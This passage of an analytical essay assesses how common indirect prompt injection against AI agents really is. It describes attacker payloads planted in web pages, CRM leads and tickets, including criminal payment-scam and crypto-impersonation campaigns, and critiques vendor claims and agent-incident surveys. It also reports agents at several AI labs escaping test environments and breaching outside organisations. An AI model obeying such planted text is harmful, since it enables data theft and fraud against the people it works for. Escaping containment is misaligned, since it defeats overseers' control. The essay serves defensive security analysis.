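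Unit 42 rated each attack by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which attacks succeeded. A page that tells an agent to destroy data is therefore rated critical even if every agent ignores it. This is a sensible way to sort threats, but readers may take "critical" to mean that data was destroyed. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, and the article recommends four of the company's products.

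Other security companies reported similar findings. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that the danger depends on the agent's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is "low-risk". By that measure, an agent with access to a CRM and an email tool is high-risk. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* combines Forcepoint's work with Google's and describes an open web "slowly but surely filling up" with traps. Google's own account is milder and describes pranks and experiments.

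Zscaler's researchers found the clearest sign of criminal effort. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, they documented two campaigns, one that used fake software documentation for a payment scam and another that impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers also raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them, which someone playing a prank would probably not have bothered to do.

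This evidence all concerns agents that read the web. A malicious sales lead is in one company's private database, where Common Crawl can't reach it. Google's search would also have missed many attacks written as polite requests, such as Tenable's request for three reservations. Salesforce and ServiceNow could search leads and tickets in a similar way for customers who agree. A count of planted records would help customers judge their risk more than another demonstration would.

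The public accounts of the eleven findings include no confirmed theft by a criminal. For most of the findings, the vendor or the press reported no known exploitation, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because such thefts are hard to recognise.

Some kinds of theft would be hard to hide for long, though. Criminals who steal customer lists for ransom contact the victim and often publish samples. If they had been stealing CRM data through lead forms on a large scale, some victims would probably have traced the loss to an agent by now. A competitor who took one price list would do neither, so occasional theft is much harder to rule out than mass theft.

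### Surveys of "agentic" incidents

Surveys seem to point to a far bigger problem. In October 2026, Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reported on a ServiceNow poll of security leaders in which 88% of UK firms had suffered an agent-related security incident within a year. IT Finanzmagazin's *ServiceNow-Studie warnt vor Sicherheitsrisiken durch unkontrollierte KI-Agenten* (2026) gave the figure for Germany as 92%. Jagran's *भारतीय कंपनियों पर मंडरा रहा नया खतरा* also reported 92% for India and gave the sample as 500 security chiefs.

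"Agentic security incident" is a broad term that could cover a customer list stolen through a planted ticket, an agent that emailed the wrong colleague, or an agent that had been given too much access. ServiceNow's security chief, Ben de Bont, referred to the year's high-profile agent incidents when he presented the results. Kelly's examples are agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that got out of test environments. In OpenAI's case, they breached outside organisations, including Hugging Face. These incidents were serious, but none involved an outsider planting text in a business record.

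The sample matters too. In the German results, 54% of firms ran between 100 and 999 agents and 29% ran more than 1,000. Most German businesses are small, so the poll must have covered mainly large companies or unusually heavy users of AI. A firm with 1,000 agents will have an incident under almost any broad definition. If each agent independently had a one-in-500 chance of causing an incident in a year, the firm would have an 86% chance of at least one.

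Only 59% of the German security teams had a complete, current list of their agents. The others could have missed incidents, so the survey may undercount some kinds of event even though its wording inflates the total.

ServiceNow, a platform vendor, has the same commercial incentive as the startups. CX Today describes its growing range of products for securing agents and responding to incidents. The survey found that only 13% of firms worldwide had a sound security concept on five criteria. These included clear responsibility and visibility of agents, needs that such products can serve.

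Results from other polls ranged from 65% to 98%. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the lowest figure, from the research firm EMA. According to The Paypers, a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, commissioned by the security company Token Security, found incidents at nearly two-thirds of organisations. Economist Enterprise (2026) surveyed more than 800 people, with support from the data security company Rubrik, and reported the 98% figure.

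| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EMA, published September 2026 | Agents acting beyond their intended scope | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | An agent-related security incident in the past year | Nearly two-thirds |
| ServiceNow, October 2026 | An agent-related security incident in the past year | 88% (UK), 92% (Germany) |
| Economist Enterprise, June 2026 | A "disruptive agent-related incident" | 98% |

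The Cloud Security Alliance's survey comes closest to measuring the harm shown in the demonstrations. Of the organisations that had incidents, 61% reported exposed data, which is about 40% of everyone surveyed. But data can be exposed without an attacker, for example when an agent opens a folder that was shared too widely. These percentages are good evidence that large companies have trouble controlling their agents, but they show almost nothing about how often prompt injection is the cause.

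### Whether the commercial motive helps or harms

The motive has encouraged companies to overstate their findings. For example, Zenity claimed to have taken an entire CRM, and AppOmni called BodySnatcher the most severe flaw of its kind.

Vendors exaggerate too, by overstating how secure their products are. AWS promised complete isolation, and Salesforce said its agents never sent email without a review. Customers could do little to check either claim until a security firm tested it. Published findings were also the main way customers learned about flaws that had no CVE.

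Probably no one would have paid for most of this work without the prospect of new customers. Universities have produced better measurements but have tested simulated agents more than commercial platforms, and vendors can keep their own staff's findings private. Some exaggeration seems acceptable in exchange for knowing that the flaws exist, provided readers don't take the firms' word for how common or damaging the flaws are.

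The firms could make their reports much more useful with little extra work and still advertise their products. They could run the final attack 20 times and publish the number of successes, show the components of any severity score, and list every setting they changed from the default.
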